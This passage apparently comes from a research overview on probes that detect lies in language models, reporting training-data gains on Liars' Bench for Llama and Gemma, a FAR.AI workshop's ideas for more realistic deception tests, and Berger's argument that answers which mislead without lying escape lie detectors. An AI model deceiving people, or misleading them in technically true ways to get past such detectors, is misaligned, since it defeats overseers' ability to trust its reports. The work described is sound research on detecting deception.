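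Training on the subject model's own lies helped more. Replacing the standard instruction pairs with 3,285 labelled answers from Llama raised the same kind of probe's average score from 0.778 to 0.878 on the five Liars' Bench datasets, none of which it had trained on. On Gemma, the same change raised the average from 0.783 to 0.858. These are among the clearest gains from better training data, but they come from prompted lies and don't show that the probe would do any better on models trained to lie.

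Researchers need better tests as well as better probes. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that a group discussing how to evaluate detectors, at a workshop run by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave low ratings to simple instructed lies and sycophancy datasets, which it considered too easy or too far from realistic deception. The group suggested asking a model about its motives after suspicious behaviour and applying the detector to its replies. The Did-You-Lie probe already works in a similar way. The group also suggested social deception games, and debates in which a suspect model tries to persuade a judge who may have a detector.

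More realistic tests will probably include answers that mislead without lying, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag these. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, questions the assumption that detecting lies is enough to detect deception.
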